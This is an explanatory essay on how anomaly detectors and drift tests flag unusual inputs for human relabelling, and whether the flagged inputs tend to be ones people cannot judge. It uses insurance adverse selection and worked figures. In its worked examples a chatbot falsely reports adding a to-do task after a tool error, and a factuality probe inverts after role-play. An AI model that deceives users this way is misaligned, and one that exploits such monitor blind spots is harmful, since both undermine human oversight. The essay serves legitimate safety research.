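# Whether the inputs an AI flags as anomalous are the ones humans cannot judge

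## How inputs get flagged and what people are asked to decide

A machine-learning system learns from a finite set of examples and eventually receives an input that resembles none of them, called an out-of-distribution input. It is hard to predict how the system will handle such an input, so many safety proposals add a detector that flags an input when it lies outside what the system learned from, or when a concept the system learned may no longer apply. A person then decides how the intended concept applies to the flagged input, and developers feed that decision back to the system, a step called relabelling. This saves human attention because people look only at the unusual cases, but it works only if they can tell what the right answer is in those cases. If detectors mostly flag inputs that nobody can judge, they do little good even when they flag the right inputs.

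Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, illustrate the scheme with a to-do list. They train a guard model, a second AI model that reads a chatbot's conversations and labels each one safe or unsafe. In the training conversations, the chatbot's calls to outside tools always succeed and the label is always "safe". After deployment, a user asks the chatbot to add the task "buy groceries". The tool returns an error, but the chatbot replies that it has added the task. The guard model labels the conversation safe because tool calls and safety always went together in its training data. A separate detector scores how far the conversation is from that data, and the error raises the score enough to flag the conversation for the developer to review. Anyone who reads the error and then the reply can tell in seconds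 that the chatbot deceived the user and that the right label is "unsafe". The detector is meant to find unusual conversations like this one so that a person can judge them, but in Feng and colleagues' tests the detectors caught few of this kind.

### How a learned concept stops applying

Developers take some of a trained system's internal patterns to stand for human ideas, such as "safe" or "true". The link between a pattern and its intended meaning is a concept mapping, and training supports it only for cases like the training examples. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI safety researcher gives a toy example. An AI learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the text agree in every picture, so mapping "happy" to either one fits the data equally well. Once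 the AI can alter the text, the two will disagree in some pictures. The system will still label those pictures, and no error message will show that the labels have lost their meaning.

The way a model represents factual and non-factual answers can also change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions on basic facts, paired each with both the right and the wrong answer, and recorded the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) as it processed the answer. They used these to fit a direction in activation space that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which a chatbot talks enthusiastically about chakras and ends by describing itself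 as a god, and measured again. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the direction had inverted, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same.

A developer who spot-checked this "factuality" probe with science questions would therefore find that it worked. Lampinen and colleagues had already tried to make the probe more robust by including prompts that told the model to give the opposite of every real answer. They acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts and have not established the mechanism. The smallest model they tried also showed little change, and stories framed openly as fiction moved the representations much less. They suspect that the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. Either way, a monitor built on that direction would produce wrong classifications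 that look exactly like its correct ones.

### What the detectors measure

One family of detectors works on activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a trained image classifier and write $f(x)$ for the activations that picture $x$ produces just before the output layer. For each class $c$ they average the activations of its $N_c$ training pictures, and they compute one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, from all $N$ pictures:

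$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

A new picture gets the score

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top\, \hat\Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the picture to the centre of a class, and the maximum selects the nearest class. A score far below zero means the picture is far from every class. The inverse covariance $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the distance by how much the training data vary in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance along the first and 100 along the second. For language models, Feng and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the activations of safe training conversations and use the distance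 from it directly as the anomaly score.

Lee and colleagues tested their method on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred categories, using scene photographs from a different collection as the foreign inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it caught 90.9% of the foreign ones, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. But the method measures distance in the network's own features, which can make it unreliable. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that performance varied a great deal from model to model, because the lengths of the activation vectors varied so much that the Gaussian assumption broke down. Rescaling every vector to the same length improved performance consistently across 44 models. Even then, as Feng and colleagues point out, a network's representations can collapse distinctions that did not matter in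 training. Two inputs that differ in a way a person would care about may land on nearly the same point, and no distance formula can then separate them.

Perplexity measures surprise at the text. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a language model to predict safe conversations word by word, or more exactly token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the model gives token $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ after everything before it, the perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

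$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

Because this is an average over the whole text, it can miss a short anomaly. If a conversation has 400 tokens with a typical log-loss of 2 each, and five of them jump to 10, the mean rises from 2 to 2.1 and the perplexity from about 7.4 to 8.2, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in the failed tool calls, where only a few tokens reveal the problem. Perplexity worked better on gushing flattery, which spreads its unusual wording over the whole reply.

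An ensemble is several models trained for the same job. They should agree on familiar inputs, where the training data determine the answer, and may diverge elsewhere. Feng and colleagues train five guard models and take the highest of their five danger scores, $\max_i S_i(x)$, so one high score is enough to raise the result. This measures how far the training data leave the answer undetermined, and it works only if the models can differ. The five models' outputs were highly correlated, and the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model.

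Turning any of these scores into a flag requires a threshold. Feng and colleagues set it so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations score above it. This fixes the flag rate, the fraction of inputs that a detector flags, only for conversations of that kind. The flag rate for unfamiliar inputs can vary, and might be tiny for one kind of novelty and close to 100% for another.

### Drift in a stream of data

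A drift test compares batches of inputs over time instead of scoring each input separately. Two kinds of change are relevant. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the rule that gives the right label stays the same. For example, a spam filter trained on English mail starts to receive Portuguese mail, but what counts as spam stays the same. In a concept shift, the right label for the same kind of input changes, as when a user who wanted a shop's newsletter in spring considers it junk by autumn. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label, covariate shift changes $P(X)$ and concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$. The literature on data streams also calls them virtual and real drift, respectively.

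Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, shows that the two standard groups of tests are each blind on one side. Error-based tests, such as DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley, watch the rate of a model's mistakes. Mistakes can increase under either sort of shift, so the alarm does not reveal which one occurred. Input-based tests train a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones, and raise an alarm when it succeeds. The one that Oda ran caught the covariate shift and missed every concept shift. Oda's alternative splits the total change into two parts. Let $Z$ record whether an example comes from the old batch or the recent one. Then

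$$I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y \mid X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The term $I(Z;X)$ measures how well the inputs alone give away the batch, and $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ measures how much the labels add. The second term is zero whenever the labelling rule has not changed, however far the inputs have moved.

This monitor made no errors on Oda's artificial streams, but there were few of them and Oda chose them. Concept shift shows up only through labels, so the test depends on people or some other source of truth already supplying correct answers. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 samples, the monitor found concept shift exactly 1,000 samples later, but the delay did not affect its detection of covariate shift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, likewise limits monitoring without labels to changes in the inputs,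 and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds only the case in which inputs and rule change together.

The other feature is that the two terms together cannot exceed $\ln 2$, because $Z$ has only two values. If old and recent inputs barely overlap, $I(Z;X)$ is close to that maximum, so the second term must be small whether or not the old rule still holds. Above 90% of the maximum, a cut-off Oda set as a design choice, the monitor reports "incomparable". So when recent inputs are most unlike the old ones, the data cannot settle whether the old rule still holds, and somebody has to decide.

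Some concept shifts also have no natural moment for an alarm. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt changes from gradual ones, in which the old and new concepts coexist for a while, and incremental ones, in which a concept changes continuously with no clear before and after.

### From a repainted car to a new ontology

Both kinds of shift leave the list of possible labels unchanged, but an input can also belong to a new class that isn't on the list. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, has no correct label for photographs of house numbers, which Lee and colleagues used as foreign inputs. Relabelling takes little effort here, provided that people can name what they are looking at. Lee and colleagues add a class without retraining the network by computing the mean activation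 of a set of labelled pictures of the new class and folding their covariance into the shared covariance.

An ontology change goes further, because the system comes to describe the world in categories that do not match human ones. Armstrong's examples come mostly from physics. Inertial mass made sense in a Newtonian universe, but the Newtonian framework is incompatible with a constant speed of light. He uses the term "model splintering" for this kind of breakdown in the features or concepts on which someone built a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to the new framework.

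Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from trivial cases, such as whether a car painted a new colour is still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it may be quite unclear what to do. But the size of the change doesn't determine how hard the question is. Mass went through a revolution in physics, yet according to Armstrong the old concept has only one real successor. Temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, defined by energy and entropy, and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one. A system's ontology can also change because it acquires a better model of a world that has stayed the same. A test that compares this month's inputs with last month's would not detect that change.

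Minor splintering happens constantly. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the Bitcoin blockchain is longer almost every day than it has ever been, so almost every day is, strictly speaking, unprecedented. Armstrong agreed, and replied that human judgement is very clear about which novelties are irrelevant. Oda met this problem in practice. A feature that only increases with time lets a classifier separate any two batches, even when nothing of interest has changed, so Oda removes such features by hand. Someone has therefore judged which differences matter before any input is flagged.

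### When a person can judge a flagged input

Whether people can judge an input depends on more than the input. It depends on who the judge is, how long the judge has, and what tools are at hand. An input $x$ is judgeable, for a judge $J$ with time $t$ and tools $K$, if the judge labels it correctly at some stated rate $r$:

$$\Pr\big[J_{t,K}(x) = y^*(x)\big] \ge r,$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the correct label.

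Whether people can judge a flagged input can depend on the time limit alone. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check, which ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports goes to a human. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests spiked, a backlog built up, and some answers arrived late enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. A single dark signal is presumably easy to judge, but with many cars waiting for the same staff, some requests could not be judged in the time a car can reasonably stand in the road.

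Under this definition, judgement can fail because the judge has no answer, because the judge has a wrong answer, or because no correct answer $y^*(x)$ exists.

A person may not understand the flagged input. A developer can look at a flagged picture, but if the detector flags an abstract concept inside a planning system, there may be nothing to show except a list of activations that nobody can interpret. The reviewer can at least answer "I don't know", which is honest and doesn't damage the training data.

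It is worse when a reviewer misunderstands an input but is confident in the verdict. Suppose the reviewer of the to-do list conversation sees the chatbot's cheerful reply but not the error above it, and marks the conversation safe. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add anomalies they have found to be harmless to the training data, so that the detector stops flagging similar ones. This is sensible when the verdict is right, but a wrong verdict teaches the guard model the reviewer's mistake and stops the detector from raising flags that might have exposed it.

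A person may also understand an input fully when it is unsettled whether the concept applies to it. Astronomers encountered something close to this in the Hubble telescope's archive. ESA/Hubble's *Astrophysical anomalies from Hubble's archive* describes how they trained an AI tool on examples of the unusual objects they hoped to find, had it rank the archive's images, and inspected the results themselves. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 anomalies among almost 100 million image cutouts. Live Science's *Hundreds of new 'anomalies' in Hubble data defy explanation* quotes officials as saying that several dozen fitted no existing classification scheme. Further observation may show that some of those belong to a known type. For the others, astronomers will have to choose between broadening an existing category and creating a new one.

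When the concept is a human value, Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but have not yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are underdefined. If a robot that should put one block on top of another merely flips it over, anyone watching can tell that this was not the idea, and one more round of feedback supplies the missing detail. Human rights, Armstrong suggests, have been fairly easy to extend so far partly because the line between human and non-human is clear in practice. It would not be clear if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, with minds unlike ours and perhaps no interest in some of the things we value. For an underdefined preference like this, more feedback will not uncover an answer that people already hold, so the system needs some other way to resolve the ambiguity. A reviewer who has to enter a label will usually enter one anyway, and the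 training data will then contain a new decision in the same format as an ordinary fact.

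## What adverse selection of flagged inputs would mean

If one input in a thousand is impossible for humans to judge, a reviewer who saw a random sample of an AI system's inputs would rarely see one. But reviewers see the inputs the detector flags, and a much larger share of those may be impossible to judge. Insurers face a similar problem, which economists call adverse selection, when the people who apply for policies are riskier than the general population.

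### Selection in insurance markets

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses adverse selection to explain why people over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. Raising the premium may not cover the insurer's risk, because applicants can judge their own health better than the insurer can. Each increase drives away the healthier applicants and leaves a sicker pool, which requires another increase. There may be no premium at which the insurer can sell policies.

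Akerlof's main example, the used-car market, shows that adverse selection can stop trade entirely. Suppose the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, owners know the quality of their own cars, and an owner will sell at a price $s$ (up to 2) if the car's quality is below $s$. The cars on offer then have an average quality of $s/2$. Buyers value each unit of quality at 1.5 but can't tell the cars apart, so they would pay at most $1.5 \times s/2 = 0.75s$, which is less than $s$. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

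*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) models insurers that compete on both the price and the amount of cover. Customers differ only in how likely they are to have an accident, which they know and the insurers don't. High-risk and low-risk customers cannot go on sharing one contract, because a rival can offer slightly less cover for a lower premium, which only low-risk customers prefer. The shared contract is then left with high-risk customers and loses money. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk and low-risk customers accept partial cover, so each customer's choice reveals their risk to the insurer.

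Selection can also favour the insurer, which is now usually called advantageous selection. Hemenway (1992), in *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, suggested that cautious people take precautions and also buy insurance, and cited survey evidence that drivers with liability cover were less likely to drink and drive. Cutler, Finkelstein and McGarry (2008), in *Preference Heterogeneity and Insurance Markets*, found the same pattern in American long-term care insurance. Older people who always wore a seat belt were 3.7 percentage points more likely to hold a policy and 5.3 points less likely to enter a nursing home over the following years. Einav and Finkelstein (2023), in *Empirical analyses of selection and welfare in insurance markets*, report that brokers jokingly describe the buyers as "healthy, wealthy, and anxious".

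Cutler and colleagues also reviewed evidence from several markets and found that the direction of selection varied. Higher-risk people tended to hold more insurance for acute medical care and more annuities, where the risk to the company is that the customer lives a long time. Life insurance and long-term care insurance showed either no selection or advantageous selection. Theory alone could not predict the direction in a given market, and it can't predict it for detectors either.

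### Where the comparison fails

Insurance buyers act on what they know about their own risk. A detector has no motive, and Mahalanobis distance and perplexity don't measure whether people can judge an input. If flags contain too many unjudgeable inputs, it must be because the features that make an input unlike the training data also tend to make it hard for people to judge. That correlation could be strong, weak or negative. Hemenway's cautious drivers are therefore a closer parallel than Akerlof's car owners. The drivers buy insurance because they are cautious, not because they know they are good risks, and cautious people also tend to drive sober.

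Flags also lack the feedback that can destroy an insurance market. Raising a detector's threshold is a little like raising a premium, since only the more extreme cases remain, but those cases don't force the developer to raise the threshold again. Relabelling does change the mix of later flags, however. Insurers in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model can also learn each customer's risk from which contract the customer picks, and a developer can't do the same with inputs because they don't make choices.

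The biggest difference from insurance is who gains from advantageous selection. An insurer benefits when bad risks stay away. If a detector never flagged inputs that humans cannot judge, its reviewers would have only easy cases, but possibly nobody else would benefit, because the hard inputs would still reach the AI system, which would handle them with no human check.

### From flag rates to the mix of flags

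Suppose a share $p$ of all inputs is unjudgeable for a given judge with given time and tools. The detector flags a fraction $u$ of the unjudgeable inputs and a fraction $j$ of the judgeable ones. Flagged unjudgeable inputs then make up $pu$ of the whole stream and flagged judgeable inputs make up $(1-p)j$, so the unjudgeable share of flags is

$$\frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)j}.$$

This follows from Bayes' rule, and it has long been a problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small installation that produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are still false. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Harmless records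 so outnumber intrusions that the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

Axelsson's figures are discouraging because an alarm about a harmless record wastes the operator's time. For relabelling, the same arithmetic is partly good news, because the flagged inputs that humans can judge far outnumber the ones they can't. Some of those judgeable inputs, like the "buy groceries" conversation, are what the detector is meant to find.

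### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that detectors flag the inputs people cannot judge can mean at least three things. The first is that unjudgeable inputs make up a larger share of the flags than of the stream, which is adverse selection as defined here and holds exactly when $u > j$. The second is that most flagged inputs are unjudgeable, which requires $pu > (1-p)j$. The third is that unjudgeable flagged inputs account for most of the expected harm from reviewers' mistakes, which also depends on how often reviewers err and how much harm their errors cause.

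As an invented example, let $p = 0.1\%$, $u = 90\%$ and $j = 2\%$. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are unjudgeable, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 19,980 of the 999,000 judgeable ones. About 4.3% of the 20,880 flags that reviewers receive are therefore unjudgeable. That is 43 times the share in the stream, so the adverse selection is severe, but about 96% of the flags are still judgeable. With these flag rates, $p$ would have to exceed about 2.2% before most of the flags were unjudgeable.

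Suppose that reviewers err on half of the unjudgeable flags, which is no better than chance for a yes/no label, and on 2% of the others. They would make 450 errors on the 900 unjudgeable flags and about 400 on the 19,980 judgeable ones. If an error on an unjudgeable input does 100 times as much harm as one on a judgeable input, the expected loss is 45,000 units from the unjudgeable flags and about 400 from the rest. The unjudgeable flags are 4.3% of the total but account for about 99% of the expected loss.

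In this example, the flags are enriched in unjudgeable inputs and the harm is concentrated in those flags, but they are not a majority. Unjudgeable inputs can also be a majority of the flags without adverse selection. An AI system that worked mainly on problems beyond human reach might have $p = 60\%$. If its detector flagged 50% of the unjudgeable inputs and 60% of the judgeable ones, selection would be advantageous, but about 56% of the flags would still be unjudgeable. Harm can be concentrated without adverse selection too. If the detector in the main example flagged both kinds of input at 2%, one in a thousand flags would be unjudgeable, and those flags would carry about 71% of the expected loss.

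The claims call for different responses. If there is only enrichment, a developer can't estimate the quality of relabelling from a random sample of inputs. In the main example, reviewers would get about 2% of a random sample wrong but about 4% of the flags, even though their skill is the same. If most flags are unjudgeable, reviewers would spend most of their effort on questions they can't answer, which is the clearest way the plan could fail. If only the harm is concentrated, reviewers may relabel 96% of the flags well and the plan may still do most of its damage through the other 4%. Much would then depend on whether reviewers can recognise the inputs they can't judge.

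### How the answer moves

It is easier to see what each number does if the formula is written as odds. Let $e_u$ and $e_j$ be the reviewers' error rates on unjudgeable and judgeable flags, and let $c$ be the cost of an error on the former divided by the cost of an error on the latter. Then

$$\frac{\text{unjudgeable flags}}{\text{judgeable flags}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u}{j}, \qquad \frac{\text{loss on unjudgeable flags}}{\text{loss on judgeable flags}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{u}{j}\cdot\frac{e_u}{e_j}\cdot c.$$

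The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as in the main example.

| Change | Unjudgeable share of flags | Unjudgeable share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 99% |
| $p$ falls to 0.01% | 0.4% | 92% |
| $p$ rises to 1% | 31% | over 99% |
| $u$ falls to 2%, the same as $j$ | 0.1% | 71% |
| $u$ falls to 1%, below $j$ | 0.05% | 56% |
| $j$ falls to 0.1% | 47% | over 99% |
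| $j$ rises to 10% | 0.9% | 96% |
| $e_u$ falls to 1% | 4.3% | 69% |
| $c$ falls to 1 | 4.3% | 53% |
| $c$ falls to 0.1 | 4.3% | 10% |

Detecting unjudgeable inputs better would barely raise their share of flags, which would reach only 4.8% even if $u$ rose to 100%. The flag rate for judgeable inputs, $j$, has far more effect, because at $p = 0.1\%$ there are 999 of them for every unjudgeable one. Most flagged inputs would be unjudgeable only if $j$ fell below about 0.09%.

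The rows with a low $u$ can mislead because they count only the harm that passes through reviewers. When $u$ is 1%, the detector misses 990 of the 1,000 unjudgeable inputs. The loss on flagged inputs looks smaller, but the AI system must handle those 990 on its own, and the table does not show how well it does.

The concentration of harm survives most of these changes largely because of two assumptions. The assumed error rates differ by a factor of 25 and the assumed harm per error by a factor of 100, so together they multiply the odds by 2,500 before the detector makes any difference. Doubts about the 99% figure are therefore better directed at those two factors than at the detector. The factor for harm per error could even be below 1, since astronomers who misclassify a strange galaxy do little harm, whereas a reviewer who carelessly passes an obviously deceptive conversation may do real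 damage.

In practice $u$ and $j$ also move together, because both depend on the same threshold. Feng and colleagues measured how much misaligned chatbot behaviour their monitors caught at different false-alarm rates. The combination of a guard model with Mahalanobis distance caught 34.9% on average when it flagged 0.5% of familiar, safe conversations, and 56.3% when it flagged 2%. These figures don't measure unjudgeable inputs, but they can stand in for $u$ and $j$ to illustrate the effect. With $p = 0.1\%$, the unjudgeable share of flags is 6.5% at the stricter setting and 2.7% at the looser one. So a developer who raises the threshold to reduce reviewers' work gets fewer flags, but a larger share of them are unjudgeable, and more unjudgeable inputs pass without review. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the extreme case for systems that flag people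 as suspects, where a very strict rule can make almost every flag correct but flags almost nobody.

### The numbers that are missing

None of these works on monitoring gives a value for $p$. A benchmark could not easily supply one, because its builders choose how many cases of each kind to include. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about misuse, which is far more common in benchmarks than in any real deployment. A test set full of hard cases could help to estimate $u$, but it would not show how common such cases are. $p$ also varies over time, and it must have risen sharply for Waymo's staff when requests backed up during the San Francisco power failure.

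The flag rates are not much better known. Feng and colleagues sorted conversations by whether the chatbot behaved badly, not by whether a reviewer could tell. Their 1% flag rate on familiar, safe conversations does not give $j$ either, because $j$ is an average over all inputs people can judge, including those that are new but easy. Suppose 95% of judgeable inputs are familiar and the detector flags 1% of them, while the other 5% are new but easy and it flags 60% of those. Then $j$ is almost 4%, and about three quarters of the flags on judgeable inputs come from the new ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a related warning that a limit on the overall false-alarm rate does not limit the rate in the worst-affected group.

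Human error on flagged inputs is hard to estimate because the flag can change how people judge. In *Selection in Insurance Markets*, Einav and Finkelstein (2011) point out that insured people may have higher costs because worse risks bought insurance, or because people take less care once they are insured (moral hazard). Similarly, reviewers may do badly on flagged inputs because the inputs are harder, or because the reviewers behave differently. Axelsson cites research on plant control rooms which suggests that most operators lose faith in an alarm when half its warnings are false. A reviewer who has just seen twenty easy flags may well approve the next input without checking it carefully. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who knew that an AI system had withheld its prediction and left the case to them. Withholding predictions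 reduced the harm from over-reliance on wrong ones, but it increased false negatives. So $e_u$ and $e_j$ partly depend on what reviewers know about why a case has reached them, and an error rate measured in ordinary work may not apply to flagged inputs.

The cost ratio is the least known quantity. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* allows for a threshold that weighs the benefit of catching a problem against the cost of a false alarm, but its experiments use a false-alarm budget and don't measure the costs in particular applications. For values that are still underdefined, the calculation is impossible because there are no correct labels against which to count reviewers' errors.

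## The case that flagged inputs are the ones people cannot judge

Nobody has measured how often detectors flag inputs that people can't judge, but there is an argument for expecting these to make up most flagged inputs as AI systems improve. The argument, which no single source states in full, concerns the overlap between the inputs a system treats as normal and the inputs people can judge. Its parts come from the design of detectors, a failed 1992 experiment with handwritten digits, and AI safety researchers who ask what a person could do with an alarm from a system that represents the world differently than people do.

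### Two overlapping regions

$F$ is the set of inputs a system finds familiar, and $H$ is the set people can judge with a given amount of time and given tools. Flagged inputs fall outside $F$. Developers of detectors accept this more or less by definition, since Lee and colleagues and Feng and colleagues flag inputs for being far from the training data. People can judge only the inputs in $H$. The digit experiment supports this for pictures, and two AI safety researchers, Steven Byrnes and Paul Christiano, raise a similar difficulty for AI systems whose thinking people can't follow. The last premise is that $F$ grows with the system's capability until it contains all of $H$. Any input the system still finds unfamiliar is then outside $H$, so people can't judge it.

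The claim that $F$ will cover $H$ has the least support. Byrnes expects an advanced AI's picture of the world to keep changing in ways that are hard for people to follow. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, also expects AI systems to use concepts that people lack, though he thinks people could learn them. Both views imply that $F$ will extend beyond $H$, but $F$ could extend far beyond $H$ without covering all of it.

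Suppose a system meets 1,000 equally common inputs, of which people can judge 700.

| System | Familiar | Familiar and judgeable | Flagged and judgeable | Flagged and unjudgeable | Unjudgeable share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 600 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Improved, mostly inside $H$ | 800 | 680 | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Improved until $F$ covers $H$ | 850 | 700 | 0 | 150 | 100% |
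| Improved, mostly outside $H$ | 800 | 520 | 180 | 20 | 10% |

In the first three rows, the number of unjudgeable flags falls from 200 to 150, but their share rises because the easy flags disappear faster. The system in the last row has as many familiar inputs as the one in the second row, but 90% of its flags are easy because it has learned mostly about things people can't judge. So the effect of growing capability on the share of unjudgeable flags depends on whether a system becomes familiar with the things people understand before the things they don't.

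Even if a detector flags every unjudgeable input, most of the inputs it flags may still be judgeable, because real detectors also flag some familiar inputs by mistake. If one input in a thousand is unjudgeable, and a detector flags all of those and 1% of the rest, only about 9% of the flagged inputs are unjudgeable. In the table, where 30% of inputs are unjudgeable, the same rate of mistakes would still leave about 96% of flagged inputs unjudgeable once $F$ covers $H$. The strong conclusion therefore holds only if the system often works beyond human judgement or the detector has very few false alarms.

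### The blurred digits

The 1992 experiment belongs to active learning, in which a learning algorithm chooses which examples are labelled. Researchers hope this reduces the number of labels needed. In Kevin Lang and Eric Baum's version, the algorithm could also generate its own inputs and request labels for them. Computer scientists call these requests membership queries.

Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, had already shown how much an algorithm can gain by choosing which points to have labeled. They worked with small neural networks in which each hidden unit draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs. Their algorithm takes one positive and one negative example. At least one boundary must cross the straight line between them, so the algorithm asks for the label of the midpoint. If that point is positive, a boundary lies between it and the negative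 example, and the algorithm next asks about the midpoint of that half. Each answer halves the segment known to contain a crossing, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of the original line. A more elaborate search finds more points on the same boundary until the algorithm has enough to solve a set of equations for the unit's weights.

On one task with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, the query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. Backpropagation, the standard training method, used 150 hours of computing time and accounted for only 90% of the training data. But the answers to the method's queries came from another network, which returns an output for any point, even one that would make little sense to a person.

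Lang and Baum then tried the approach on handwritten digits, with people giving the answers, in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used*. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that a typical query was something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. They blame these queries for the failure of the whole attempt. Settles's *Active Learning Literature Survey* describes many of the images as hybrid characters with no recognisable symbol.

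The algorithm queried the images whose labels would be most informative. These lie near the boundary between two digits and look partly like both. The method was not designed to select images that people find hard, but Angluin and colleagues note that people are normally inconsistent about the exact edge of a concept, so the people labeling the images were uncertain in the same region as the algorithm. This is close to the adverse selection that the two-region argument predicts, and it happened without any superhuman system.

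The halving procedure also makes the questions progressively harder, because each correct answer moves the next question closer to the boundary. It also handles mistakes badly. Suppose the true boundary lies 40% of the way from a 5 to a 7, and a person wrongly calls the midpoint a 5. The algorithm will then search only the half nearer the 7. Even if every later answer is correct, each one will move the search back towards the midpoint, and the algorithm will end up with a very precise estimate of 50% instead of 40%.

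Angluin and colleagues responded by studying learners whose teachers may answer "I don't know". In one version of their model, any classification of those inputs counts as correct. They reason that if a person can't tell what a blur is, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it. That's reasonable for digits but not for an AI system's plan, which may have serious consequences even if no one can classify it.

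Angluin and colleagues also compared teachers who admit ignorance with teachers who give wrong answers. In their setting, the learner can also propose a complete rule and receive a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Anything that can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently when the teacher says "I don't know" instead. It was an open question whether the reverse holds, but they constructed a class of concepts for which wrong answers require far more questions. The number of questions a learner needs can therefore depend heavily on whether people recognise the inputs they can't judge.

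### Real inputs and invented ones

The obvious objection to Lang and Baum's experiment is that the algorithm generated its own inputs. According to Settles, researchers proposed two alternatives partly to avoid this problem. In stream-based sampling, real inputs arrive one at a time and the algorithm selects which ones to send for labelling. In pool-based sampling, the algorithm selects from a large collection of real inputs. Settles argues that the requests for labels will then make sense, because the inputs come from the real world.

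A detector that watches an AI system's incoming data works much more like stream-based sampling than like Lang and Baum's algorithm. Another advantage of real data is that they are more likely to have a correct label. The person who wrote a messy digit normally meant it as a 5 or a 7, even if a reader can't tell which, whereas an image that an algorithm has blended from both may have no correct label.

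*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) allows an algorithm to invent inputs only if they differ from a real example in at most $r$ features. With $r = 0$ the algorithm can use only real examples, and with $r$ equal to the total number of features it can ask about any input. Bary's *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) shows that changing even a single feature makes learning strictly more powerful than it is with real examples alone. A larger $r$ allows an algorithm to learn more, but it also takes the questions further from anything a person would recognise, so a person is less likely to be able to answer them.

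People can judge some invented inputs, though. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) asked people a different question. They used an image generator to produce rows of pictures that gradually turned from one class into another, such as from a 0 into an 8, and asked people to mark where the change happened. Ten people each marked the same ten rows in each of three collections. Their marks differed from the average by about one picture for digits photographed on streets, about four for handwritten digits, and nine for shoes and handbags, where people saw no change at all in half of the rows.

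Huijser and van Gemert also added artificial errors to see how much disagreement their method could tolerate. Its advantage over ordinary labelling disappeared when the marks were off by about four pictures on the digits and about five on the shoes and handbags. People disagreed about the shoes and handbags by much more than that. Huijser and van Gemert attribute this inconsistency to the generator, which had learned that collection badly. They also expect people to have much more trouble marking such changes in speech, text or raw sensor data, unless there is a good way to display them.

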